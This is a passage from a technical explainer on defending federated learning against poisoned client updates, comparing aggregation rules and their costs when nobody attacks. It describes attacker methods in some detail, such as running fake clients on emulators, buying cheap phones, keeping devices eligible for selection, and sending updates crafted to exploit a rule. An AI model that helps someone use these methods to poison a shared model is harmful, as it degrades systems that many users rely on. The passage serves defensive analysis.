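If the server weights clients by how much data they have, a cap of 100 times the average is far too loose, because one client at the cap, in a round with 49 average clients, would have 67% of the total weight. A cap of twice the average would reduce that to 4%. But a tight cap also discards data from honest heavy users, so the operator should measure how much accuracy it loses when there is no attack, as with any other defence.

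### Can an attacker simply add fake clients?

The case that attackers control only a small share of clients depends largely on cost. Shejwalkar and colleagues say an attacker could gain control of many phones by buying them at about $25 each and unlocking their software, renting access to phones that someone else has already hacked, or compromising a popular app. The attacker must then avoid malware scanners and keep its code working as the target app changes. They add that anyone with such access to other people's phones could make more money from stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer could reach a large share of clients, but would probably control the server too, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

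These arguments apply most strongly to an attacker who hijacks other people's phones. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, agree that hijacking a large fraction of real clients is too expensive. Their attack, PoisonedFL, instead uses fake clients, which they say an attacker can run on a laptop with Android emulators. By default they assume one fake client for every five genuine ones, or about 17% of the total.

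Fake clients remove the trade-off behind the 0.1% and 0.01% limits. The attacker writes their software, so the attacker can send any update without breaking into a device, and also receives the shared model from the server. This gives the attacker a model poisoner's powers and possibly control of more clients than a data poisoner could have.

Whether this works depends on how well the server can recognise a real phone, for instance through device attestation, in which a phone proves that it is genuine hardware running unmodified software. Shejwalkar and colleagues point to SafetyNet, Android's attestation service at the time, and assume that production systems are adequately protected against fake clients. If an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, they argue, the company should fix that before it deploys federated learning. Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker can get fake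 clients in. Neither assumption holds everywhere. If a server accepts any device, its operator has no basis for expecting an attacker to control only 0.01% of clients. A server with strict attestation should be able to reject clients running on a laptop, but it also shuts out honest users whose phones can't pass the check.

Attestation doesn't stop someone who buys real phones, leaves their software unmodified and feeds them bad data. At $25 a phone, controlling 0.1% of a billion clients would cost $25 million, but controlling 0.1% of a million clients would cost only $25,000. An assumed percentage of malicious clients that is safe for Gboard may therefore be too low for a small app, or for a model that a large app trains only for speakers of one language.

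The attacker can also get its phones picked more often. The server draws only from phones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi, and an attacker can keep its phones in that state all day. If honest phones qualify a tenth of the time, an attacker with 0.1% of all phones has about 1% of the phones available at any moment.

The malicious clients don't all have to belong to one attacker. The XFED attack (2026) doesn't require malicious clients to coordinate, so separate groups could add to the total without knowing about each other. An estimate based on what one attacker can afford would then be too low.

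No case of untargeted poisoning against a production federated system appears to be publicly documented. That is weak evidence of safety, because an operator may never notice a loss of a few points of accuracy and has little reason to publicise one. Fake accounts are common. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion of them that year, but an account is much easier to fake than a phone that passes attestation.

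### From a budget to a number per round

Suppose that two million phones can take part in training, and that the operator thinks an attacker might spend $50,000. That buys 2,000 phones, or 0.1% of the total. If the attacker's phones are always available and honest phones are available a tenth of the time, the attacker controls about 1% of the available phones.

With 50 clients a round, a 1% share means half an attacker per round on average, but some rounds will contain more:

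| Number the rule tolerates | Expected rounds in 1,000 with more attackers than that |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.15 |

Setting the rule to tolerate four attackers would be enough for nearly every run of 1,000 rounds. The average is also a poor guide when a larger share of clients is malicious. If 20% are malicious, a round contains ten malicious clients on average, but about 42% of rounds contain more.

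Planning for too many attackers can increase error even when nobody attacks. In that case, the lower bound that Chen and colleagues proved for a rule's worst-case error is 0.09 if the rule tolerates four attackers among 50 clients and 0.25 if it tolerates ten. With norm bounding, the operator limits the length of each update instead of choosing a number of attackers, but if attackers control a large share of clients, their bounded updates can still add up to a large error.

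The budget in this example is a guess, so it is worth repeating the calculation with ten times the money. The guess is precise enough if the recommended defence stays the same. If the defence changes, better attestation may be worth more than a better aggregation rule.

Open training runs need a separate estimate, because anyone with suitable hardware can join and the number of participants is small. One machine among Agora's 330 is 0.3% of the total. If the machines were spread evenly over the seven stages, it would be about 2% of the machines in its stage, which average their parameters together.

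### Do contracts protect training between organisations?

In cross-silo training, every organisation takes part in every round, so sampling gives no protection. An attacker who controls any clients controls at least one organisation, which is 1% of the clients in a group of 100 banks and 10% in a group of ten hospitals.

Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless consider model poisoning impractical here, because of the contracts and the professionally maintained software. An outsider would have to break into a large company and stay there throughout training for the attack to work. By contrast, they describe ordinary data breaches as short-lived and able to steal information but not to change a company's systems. A participant would risk its contract by cheating and prosecution by hacking another participant.

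They therefore tested only data poisoning by the organisations' own customers or patients. In their simulation of 50 organisations, some users supplied bad data, either spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations. The effect was negligible even with plain averaging, because honest users outnumbered the bad ones within each organisation, or unaffected organisations outnumbered the affected ones. This is useful evidence about bad customers, but they didn't test malicious updates sent by an organisation itself.

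A contract is a good deterrent only if the other parties can detect a breach and prove who committed it, which is hard when the loss is small. Members of a training group may also be competitors with a motive to cause such a loss. A contract doesn't stop an outside intruder, and a rogue employee who already has access doesn't need to break in. A contract also doesn't prevent an honest hospital from sending bad updates after a software fault.

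Contracts and good security do make an attack less likely, which matters for the choice of defence in a small group. Suppose each of ten hospitals has a 1% chance of being compromised during training, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is compromised is then 9.6%, just above the 9% at which Defence A in the earlier invented example becomes better than plain averaging. If contracts and good security cut each hospital's risk to 0.1%, the chance that at least one is compromised falls to about 1%, and plain averaging gives better expected accuracy. The independence assumption fails if all ten use the same supplier's training software, because one intrusion at the supplier could compromise all of them, and no aggregation rule can recover an honest result when every update is malicious.

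## Choosing an aggregation rule

As long as honest clients outnumber malicious ones, a robust rule can limit the damage, but it discards some honest information. Suppose six honest clients send these values for one parameter of the model: 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.2. Their mean is 1.17, and a good rule's output stays close to that. If a seventh client sends −20, the plain average drops to −1.86 and the model moves in the wrong direction.

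### Rules that limit how hard an update can pull

Norm bounding shortens every update that is longer than a limit *c*, then averages:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \,\min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\right).$$

Here ‖*u*‖ is the length of an update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With *c* = 1.5, the −20 counts as −1.5, the honest 2.2 counts as 1.5, and the average is 0.69. The rule keeps the direction of every update and shortens only those longer than *c*, so honest clients with unusually long updates lose influence.

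Centred clipping, one of the rules in the library by González and colleagues, limits an update's distance from a reference point *v* instead of its length. The reference is usually the previous round's result:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

The server can repeat the step from the new *v*. Starting at *v* = 1.0 with τ = 0.5, one step gives 0.97. The rule discards any part of an honest update that lies more than τ from the reference, so it also slows honest clients when they all change direction together. It works badly if the reference is wrong.

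The geometric median is the point *z* with the smallest total distance to all the updates, $\sum_i \lVert z - u_i\rVert$. Every update pulls *z* towards itself with the same strength however far away it is, so −20 pulls no harder than 0.8. The server finds *z* by repeatedly taking a weighted average of all the updates, with less weight on those far from its current estimate. With a single parameter, the geometric median equals the ordinary median, which is 1.0 in the example.

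Some papers use a name similar to "geometric median" for a different rule. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) tests a "GeoMed" that has to pick one of the submitted updates. Its formula minimises the sum of *squared* distances, so it always selects the update nearest the plain mean. One attacker could move the mean far away while another submits an update there, so this rule lacks the geometric median's protection.

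### Rules that treat each parameter separately

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter, or the average of the two middle values if *n* is even. In the example it gives 1.0. The median discards much of the information in honest values when they are skewed. If four of ten clients send +1 for a parameter that affects a rare word and the other six send 0, the average is 0.4 but the median is 0, and the model learns nothing about the word from that round.

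The trimmed mean sorts the *n* values of each parameter, removes the *f* lowest and the *f* highest, and averages the rest:

$$\frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f} x_{(i)},$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the *i*-th smallest value. With *f* = 1 it removes −20 along with the honest 2.2 and gives 0.96. An honest client may lose its value for one parameter and keep it for the next. Both rules require *f* < *n*/2.

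### Rules that drop whole updates

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each update a score, its total squared distance to its nearest neighbours:

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j\rVert^2, \qquad N_i = \text{the } n-f-2 \text{ updates closest to } u_i .$$

With Krum, the server adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the other *n* − 1. In the example, Krum returns 1.0. Its original guarantee requires *n* > 2*f* + 2.

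Multi-Krum averages the *m* updates with the lowest scores, often with *m* = *n* − *f*. Keeping six of the seven removes only the −20, so the result is the honest mean, 1.17. The rule has several versions. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) describes one that selects updates one at a time, always leaving more than 2*f* + 2 unselected. With seven clients and *f* = 1, it would keep at most two updates instead of six.

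In large models, rules based on distance can miss a large change to a single parameter. Suppose two honest updates typically differ by 0.01 in each of a million parameters. The distance between them is then 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. An attacker can copy an honest update, change one parameter by 10, and be no further from the original than other honest updates are. Bulyan addresses this by selecting up to *n* − 2*f* updates as Multi-Krum does, then taking a trimmed mean of each parameter across them. It requires *n* ≥ 4*f* + 3, and at that minimum the trimmed mean averages only three values per parameter.

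Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own rule, divide-and-conquer (DnC), looks for the direction in which the updates differ most:

1. The server picks a random sample of parameters, because full updates are too long for the next step.
2. It subtracts the mean update and finds the direction of greatest variation, called the principal component.
3. It measures how far each update lies from the mean along that direction.
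4. It removes a fixed number of the furthest updates, typically about *f*, and averages the rest.

DnC is based on the idea that a malicious update can do serious harm only if it differs strongly from the honest ones in some direction. In tests on CIFAR10 with one model, the largest accuracy loss from any attack was 36.8 points with earlier robust rules and 6.1 with DnC. DnC's guarantee assumes that honest updates come from one distribution. When they don't, the direction of greatest variation may reflect an honest difference, such as the one between two languages, and DnC may remove updates from speakers of the less common one.

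The table compares the rules for a round of 50 clients with *f* = 4, where *d* is the number of parameters. Unless noted, each rule discards the amount shown whether or not anyone attacks.

| Rule | Condition | Server's work | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | None, but error grows with *f* | *nd* | Length beyond *c* |
| Centred clipping | None, but error grows with *f* | *nd* per step | Distance from the reference beyond τ |
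| Geometric median | *n* > 2*f* | *nd* per step | How far away unusual updates are |
| Median | *n* > 2*f* | *nd* log *n* | All but the two middle values of each parameter |
| Trimmed mean | *n* > 2*f* | *nd* log *n* | 8 of 50 values of each parameter |
| Krum | *n* > 2*f* + 2 | *n*²*d* | 49 updates |
| Multi-Krum (*m* = *n* − *f*) | *n* > 2*f* | *n*²*d* | 4 updates |
| Bulyan | *n* ≥ 4*f* + 3 | *n*²*d* | 8 updates, then 8 more values of each parameter |
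| DnC | *n* > 2*f* | Roughly *nd* | About 4 updates |

Krum and its variants require more computation because they compare every pair of updates. With 50 clients, that means calculating 1,225 distances, each over all of the model's parameters.

### A mild attack can make the plain average the better choice

Suppose the seventh client now sends 0.7 instead of −20. The honest mean is still 1.17.

| Rule | Attacker sends −20 | Attacker sends 0.7 |
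|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1.86 | 1.10 |
| Norm bounding, *c* = 1.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Centred clipping, *v* = 1.0, τ = 0.5 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Median and geometric median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean, *f* = 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping six | 1.17 | 0.92 |
| Bulyan | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| DnC, removing one | 1.17 | 0.92 |

When the attacker sends 0.7, the plain average is closer to the honest mean than any of the robust rules. Multi-Krum and DnC matched the honest mean exactly when the attacker sent −20, but now they are the furthest from it because they keep the attacker's value and drop the honest 2.2. The attacker's value shifts the average by 0.07, and dropping 2.2 shifts it another 0.18 in the same direction.

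The median and trimmed mean can also do worse than plain averaging in training. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) had 20% of clients flip their labels on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The model's error was 21% with plain averaging, 27% with the median and 29% with the trimmed mean. When each client held only four of MNIST's ten digits, an attack built to exploit the trimmed mean and median raised the error to 42% with the trimmed mean and 58% with the median, but only 13% with plain averaging.

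Strong attacks reverse the order, making the trimmed mean more accurate than plain averaging. When malicious clients sent large random vectors in the standard MNIST test, the error was 90% with plain averaging and 6% with the trimmed mean. An operator who tests only strong attacks will therefore overestimate how much a robust rule helps against mild ones.

### The robustness coefficient

A guarantee has to cover every attack. Let *H* be the set of *n* − *f* honest clients and $\bar u_H$ the mean of their updates. A rule's robustness coefficient is the smallest κ for which its output *F* always satisfies

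$$\lVert F - \bar u_H\rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert u_i-\bar u_H\rVert^2 .$$

The squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates, whatever the attackers send and whichever clients are honest. In the example, the honest updates have a variance of 0.22. Multi-Krum's squared error against 0.7 is 0.0625, or 0.28 times that variance, so its κ is at least 0.28. Plain averaging has an infinite κ because attackers can make its error arbitrarily large.

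Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proposed this definition in *Byzantine Machine Learning* so that each rule would have a single κ. An earlier version counted a rule as robust for any large enough κ, which made rules difficult to compare. No rule can have a κ below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), the same limit that Chen and colleagues' bound gives when the operator plans for exactly the right number of attackers.

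People had used Multi-Krum for years without a proof that it was robust. Bareilles and colleagues supply one for any *m* up to *n* − *f*, provided *n* > 2*f*. The argument has three steps:

1. The mean squared distance between pairs of honest updates is twice the honest variance, so honest clients' scores can't average more than that. The updates Multi-Krum selects have the lowest scores of all, so theirs can't either. (The proof divides each score by the number of updates it covers.)
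2. The *n* − *f* updates nearest to any selected update must include at least *n* − 2*f* honest ones. A malicious update can therefore get a low score only by staying fairly close to the honest mean.
3. At most *f* of the *m* selected updates are malicious, so averaging more updates dilutes them.

The resulting bound is

$$\kappa \le \frac{n-f}{n-2f}\,\min\!\left\{(\sqrt2+1)^2,\ \left(\frac{\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt m}+\frac{f}{m}\right)^{\!2}\right\}.$$

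The paper prints the main theorem with its inequality reversed, but the proof establishes this upper bound. When few clients are malicious, the bound improves on Krum's only if *m* exceeds about 17% of *n*. Averaging five updates out of 200 therefore gives no better guarantee than Krum.

For *m* = *n* − *f* and *n* > 3*f*, Bareilles and colleagues also show that κ is at least 4*f*/(*n* − 2*f*). They use an example with 100 clients that is much like the 0.7 attack. Ten honest clients send −1, eighty send 0, and ten attackers send slightly less than +1. Multi-Krum drops the honest −1s because they are slightly further from 0 than the attackers' values, which it keeps. It returns about +0.11, while the honest mean is −0.11. Plain averaging would return about 0, which is half the error.

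With 100 clients and *f* = 10, the bounds put κ between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum and between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum. Multi-Krum probably has the lower value, but the bounds don't prove it because the ranges overlap for every *n* and *f*. The upper bound is also loose. With *f* = 0 and *m* = *n*, Multi-Krum is the plain average of honest updates and has zero error, but the bound gives 1. Bareilles and colleagues leave tight values for the median, trimmed mean and geometric median as open problems. Their version of Krum also counts one more neighbour per score than the original, which changes its choice from 1.0 to 1.1 in the −20 example.

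A stricter definition requires a rule's error to vanish as the share of attackers falls to zero. Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities*, use it in the form

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F-\bar u_H\rVert^2 \le c\,\delta\rho^2,$$

where δ is the largest share of Byzantine clients, ρ² limits the expected squared distance between two honest updates, and *c* is a constant. Krum's worst-case error doesn't vanish in this way. Even with *f* = 0 and 100 clients, Bareilles and colleagues' lower bound for its κ is 0.96. An operator who expects few attackers or none should care about this difference, because a finite κ alone doesn't guarantee a low clean cost.

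### How much accuracy each rule loses when nobody attacks

The best-known comparison dates from 2021–2022. Shejwalkar and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 with 1,000 clients whose data differed, and recorded these accuracies:

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Clean cost in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% | – |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | 0 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | 0.4 |
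| DnC | 86.1% | 0.5 |
| Geometric median (the RFA version) | 84.6% | 2.0 |
| Median | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| Bulyan | 81.1% | 5.5 |
| Krum | 46.9% | 39.7 |

The table doesn't report the spread between seeds, so it isn't enough to rank the first five rules. It also omits the *f* that each rule was set to tolerate, so the trimmed mean may have lost no accuracy without an attack only because it removed nothing.

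Fang and colleagues' 2025 results suggest that trimming can be expensive. They set the number of values trimmed from each end to 20% of the clients by default, which removes 40% of all values. These are their errors without an attack:

| Dataset | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18% | 21% | 23% |
| HAR (phone motion sensors) | 5% | 7% | 7% |
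| Purchase | 17% | 21% | 23% |
| CelebA (is this face smiling?) | 23% | 31% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 22% | 25% | 25% |

The trimmed mean lowers accuracy by one to eight points here, and the median by zero to eight. The loss is almost invisible on MNIST. Krum's error on MNIST was 10%, twice that of plain averaging.

García-Márquez and colleagues (2025) measured 84.4% accuracy for Krum on CIFAR-10, far above the 46.9% reported in 2021. They started from a pretrained network and spread the data evenly over 200 clients, so each client's update was much more representative of the rest. Their results tables compare variants of each rule with one another but not with plain averaging, so they don't show how much accuracy Krum loses without an attack. One variant, which shortened updates to the median length and averaged the five it ranked best, reached 94.6% on the same task, so Krum fell at least ten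 points short of what was achievable.

They report 82.8% for "Bulyan" on this task, but their version averages the five updates with the lowest Krum scores and skips the trimmed mean. This is Multi-Krum with *m* = 5, so the result is weak evidence of how Bulyan performs. The 2026 figures for robust rules given earlier are accuracies under attack, so they aren't comparable with these.

### Why Krum loses so much

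Krum loses accuracy mainly because it uses only one update per round, whereas averaging 25 similar honest updates would cut the random variance to one twenty-fifth of a single update's. The loss is worse when clients' data differ, because each new shared model is one client's model, trained on that client's data alone. García-Márquez and colleagues trained a model to recognise smiles in celebrity photos. Krum's accuracy averaged 91.3% over the last ten rounds when the photos were spread evenly over 200 clients, and 72.4% when each of 1,800 clients held the photos of one celebrity.

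Distances in large models also depend too much on the largest layers. In one of García-Márquez and colleagues' networks, the first dense layer has 1.6 million parameters and the first convolutional layer only about 600. Krum's choice of update therefore depends almost entirely on the dense layer, even if the update is poor in other layers. Running Krum separately on each layer raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 84.4% to 86.5%. It didn't help on the celebrity-by-celebrity data, where comparing the directions of updates and shortening them to the median length raised accuracy from 72.4% to 87.0%.

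Averaging five updates instead of one raised accuracy from 85.2% to 88.2% on Fashion-MNIST and from 72.4% to 81.0% on the celebrity-by-celebrity data, but lowered it from 84.4% to 82.8% on CIFAR-10.

Krum is therefore a poor default. If attackers are rare, norm bounding is a sensible starting point, since it takes little computation and did not reduce accuracy in the 2021 comparison. An operator who expects several attackers in a round has reason to try Multi-Krum, DnC or a lightly trimmed mean, and should measure how much accuracy each loses without an attack, using data that differ between clients as much as the real data do. Bulyan is harder to justify because it discards more and allows fewer than a quarter of clients to be Byzantine. Mixing updates before aggregation, or using momentum to smooth them over time, can change this ranking when clients' data differ.

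### Setting *f*

The operator sets *f* to the largest number of attackers likely in one round, but each rule limits how large *f* can be. With 25 clients in a round, Bulyan's condition allows *f* up to 5, Krum's up to 11 and the trimmed mean's up to 12. An operator who has to plan for eight attackers in such a round can't rely on Bulyan's guarantee.

Suppose a second attacker also sends −20, which makes eight clients in all. These are the results with *f* set too low and set correctly:

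| Rule | Set to *f* = 1 | Set to *f* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | −2.53 | 0.93 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping *n* − *f* | −1.86 | 1.17 |

One missed attacker is enough to reverse the direction of training. The median needs no *f* and gives 0.95.

Setting *f* too high wastes honest data. With 50 clients and *f* = 24, a trimmed mean keeps only the two middle values of each parameter, which makes it the median. Multi-Krum with *f* = 24 drops 24 clients even if all 50 are honest. When the number of attackers is uncertain, shortening updates before applying the rule reduces the damage from any attacker beyond the *f* assumed. An attacker limited to −2.2 would have left the *f* = 1 trimmed mean at 0.43, still in the right direction.

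The server can also estimate *f* in each round. Fang and colleagues split the clients into two clusters by the direction of their updates and used the size of the smaller cluster as *f*. When they combined this with their own defence on MNIST, the error stayed at or below 8% under every untargeted attack they tried, compared with 5% with no attack. But the method always produces a smaller cluster, even when every client is honest. The estimate will also be too low if the attackers' updates look like honest ones.

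### Setting the clipping threshold

The example shows how norm bounding responds to its limit *c*:

| Limit *c* | No attacker | One attacker sends −20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.69 |
| 2.2 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1.17 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 1.17 | −1.86 |

A clipping limit of 0.5 shortens every honest update, so the model learns less than half as fast. Raising the server's learning rate restores the speed, but it magnifies the attacker's contribution equally and can't restore the differences in length that clipping removed. A limit of 5 or 20 doesn't shorten honest updates, but it allows the attacker a larger contribution. The best limit here is the length of the longest honest update, which is unknown in practice.

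A simple calculation gives a sense of how loose the limit can safely be. Suppose every honest update has length *L*, and their average has length *aL*, where *a* is 1 if they all agree and smaller if they don't. Attackers make up a share *s* of the round and push in the opposite direction at the limit, *c* = *kL*, with *k* ≥ 1. They cancel all honest progress when *sk* = (1 − *s*)*a*, that is, when

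$$s = \frac{a}{a+k} .$$

| Limit | Honest updates agree (*a* = 1) | Honest updates mostly cancel (*a* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical honest length (*k* = 1) | 50% | 17% |
| Five times that length (*k* = 5) | 17% | 4% |

A limit on the share of attackers that is safe when clients have similar data may be far too high when their data differ. Smaller shares still slow training.

The median length of the updates in the round is a reasonable starting point for the length limit. García-Márquez and colleagues use it because it stays within the honest range as long as honest clients are the majority. The median also falls as honest updates get shorter during training, while a fixed limit that was tight at the start may end up far too loose. Attackers can still shift the median within the honest range. If 40% of clients are malicious and all send very long updates, it moves to about the 83rd percentile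 of honest lengths.

However, a limit at the median norm shortens about half of the honest updates in every round. The operator can test several multiples of the median without an attack, then choose the smallest one whose accuracy loss is acceptable. Centred clipping needs similar tuning, but τ should be based on how far honest updates lie from the reference rather than on their length.

### Can synthetic updates make the simple rules strong enough?

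Fang and colleagues argue that the trimmed mean and median are good enough if the server first makes the set of updates more uniform. Their method, FoundationFL, works like this:

1. For each parameter, the server records the highest and lowest value any client sent. This gives two extreme vectors.
2. It scores each client by the distance from its update to the nearer of the two extremes.
3. It picks the client with the highest score and makes copies of that client's update, by default half as many as there are clients.
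4. It applies the trimmed mean or median to the real updates and the copies together.

The FoundationFL experiments cover six datasets and twelve attacks, mostly with 20% of clients malicious. Without an attack, FoundationFL with the trimmed mean had the same error as plain averaging on all six datasets, to the nearest percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the attack built to exploit the trimmed mean raised the error of the trimmed mean alone from 25% to 79%, but raised FoundationFL's from 22% to 25%. On MNIST, FoundationFL's error was at most 12% with 45% of clients malicious. FoundationFL also remained robust when the server sampled 30% of 1,000 clients each round.

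Both parts of the method matter. Using only the selected update gave an error of 91% under an attack aimed at Krum. Combining the copies and real updates with a plain average gave an error of 87% when attackers sent random vectors.

Readers have good reason to be cautious about these results. With 100 clients and 50 copies, one client supplies 51 of the 150 values for each parameter, so the method partly shares Krum's dependence on a single client. The copies make the updates look more alike without adding any information. The convergence proof also assumes that the server produces the synthetic updates from clean data of its own, but in the actual method the server has no such data.

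The selection step is a more serious problem. The paper describes a high score as a sign that an update is malicious, yet the formula copies the update with the highest score. Suppose two attackers join the six honest clients and send −20 and −9. The extremes are −20 and 2.2, and −9 is furthest from both, so the server makes four copies of −9. A trimmed mean with *f* = 2 then returns about −4, compared with 0.93 without the copies.

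By the same formula, a widely scattered random vector should score higher than an honest update, so the server should copy it. Yet FoundationFL had an error of only 5% when attackers sent such vectors in the MNIST test. The experiments may have used a different selection rule from the printed formula, so anyone planning to use the method should check which version the code implements.

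## Adapting the defence to clients whose data differ

Suppose a server receives values for one parameter from 20 clients. Eighteen send 0 and two send 1, and the operator expects up to two Byzantine clients. If the two that sent 1 are attackers, the honest mean is 0. But if they are honest clients with the only examples of a rare class, and two of the other 18 are attackers, the honest mean is 2/18, or about 0.11. The server receives the same 20 numbers in both cases, so any value it picks will be wrong by at least 1/18, or about 0.056, in one of them.

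No aggregation rule can remove this error, because the updates don't contain enough information to distinguish an attacker from an honest client with unusual data. Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues (2024) note in *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* that without some limit on how much honest clients differ, an attacker can send any vector and pretend that it came from unusual data.

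### Gradient dissimilarity

Theorists usually state this limit in terms of gradients. Let $g_i(w)$ be the gradient that honest client *i* computes on all its data for model *w*, and let $\bar g(w)$ be the mean over the set *H* of honest clients. The clients satisfy (*G*, *B*)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every *w*,

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert g_i(w)-\bar g(w)\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \bar g(w)\rVert^2 .$$

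The left side is the variance of the honest gradients. *G*² limits the variance at a model where the mean gradient is zero, which is where training without attackers would settle. *B*² lets clients differ more when the mean gradient is large, as it often is early in training.

Earlier theory mostly assumed *B* = 0, which fails even for simple problems. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one parameter and two clients, where one client's gradient is *w* and the other's is always 0. The mean is *w*/2 and the variance is *w*²/4. The variance grows without limit as *w* does, so no fixed *G*² can bound it, but *G* = 0 and *B* = 1 fit it exactly.

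### Why fewer attackers are enough when data differ

Allouah and colleagues proved that no training algorithm can guarantee a finite error unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

The breakdown point is therefore one half when *B* = 0 and lower whenever *B* is positive. An example with ten clients, two of them Byzantine, shows why:

1. Two clients have the loss 2*w*², which is lowest at *w* = 0. Two others have the loss 2(*w* − 100)², which is lowest at 100. The other six have a flat loss and always send a gradient of 0.
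2. Suppose the pair that prefers 100 is Byzantine. The eight honest gradients then have mean *w* and variance 3*w*², so *G* = 0 and *B*² = 3.
3. Suppose instead that the pair that prefers 0 is Byzantine. The honest mean is now *w* − 100 and the variance is 3(*w* − 100)², so *G* and *B* are the same as before.
4. The server receives identical gradients in both cases, but the best model is 0 in one and 100 in the other.
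5. The safest choice is 50, which leaves the honest clients' average loss 1,250 above its minimum in either case. If the second pair preferred 1,000 instead of 100, the excess would be 125,000, and it can be made as large as one likes.

With *B*² = 3, two honest clients can supply all of the learning signal, so two attackers are enough to imitate it. Two attackers among ten clients is 20%, which equals 1/(2 + 3). The published proof uses losses that are nearly flat for the six clients, but the reasoning is the same.

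Below the breakdown point, the error is finite but can't be zero if *G* is positive. For any algorithm, the worst-case excess loss is at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2,$$

where μ measures how sharply the honest clients' average loss curves around its minimum. This table gives the middle fraction for 100 clients:

| *B*² | Breakdown point | 5 Byzantine | 10 Byzantine | 20 Byzantine |
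|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.06 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 12.5% | 0.08 | 0.50 | No guarantee |

With five attackers, the floor depends almost entirely on *G*, but with 20, raising *B*² from 0 to 2 triples it. These are worst cases over all losses that satisfy the assumption, so a particular model may do better.

Allouah and colleagues also trained a simple digit classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding a single digit, and one to nine Byzantine clients that flipped the sign of their gradients. They tried the trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median, each after a mixing step described below. Training failed to converge with all four rules once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that a quarter is the limit for every possible rule on this task.

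The guarantees for existing rules stop well before the theoretical breakdown point. Gradient descent with a robust rule provably converges if κ*B*² < 1, where κ is the rule's robustness coefficient. For *B*² = 2, κ must be below 0.5. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists a bound for the trimmed mean that keeps κ below 0.5 only up to about 7% Byzantine clients, against a theoretical limit of 25%. The guaranteed convergence rate is also multiplied by 1 − κ*B*², so at κ*B*² = 0.5 training may need about twice as many rounds.

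### Client momentum removes noise but not real differences

Honest updates differ for two reasons. Clients have different data, and each usually computes its gradient on a small random batch. Client momentum reduces the second kind of difference. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed it as a defence in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021). In each round:

1. The client computes a gradient $g_t$ on a random batch.
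2. It blends that gradient with its running average, $m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)g_t$, where β is often 0.9.
3. It sends $m_t$, and the server applies a robust rule to the running averages.

If the noise is independent from round to round and the true gradient changes slowly, momentum reduces the noise variance by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β), or 19 for β = 0.9. Suppose honest gradients for one parameter have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, with all the variation due to noise. An attacker who sends −1 in every round is two standard deviations from the mean, which is easy to miss. After momentum, the honest standard deviation is 0.23 and the attacker is almost nine standard deviations away.

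However, the nurse in the keyboard example, whose honest value was −1 among football fans, would stand out just as clearly. Momentum makes any lasting difference easier to see, whether the client is malicious or honest, so a rule that discards outliers may exclude her more consistently than it would without momentum.

Momentum takes little computation, but each client has to store a vector as large as the model and take part in training regularly, so it suits hospitals or datacenter machines much better than phones. The running average also responds slowly when the right update direction changes.

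### Bucketing averages random groups first

The same three researchers proposed bucketing in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022). The server does the following in each round:

1. It shuffles the updates at random.
2. It divides them into groups, or buckets, of *s* updates.
3. It averages the updates in each bucket.
4. It applies a robust rule to the bucket averages.

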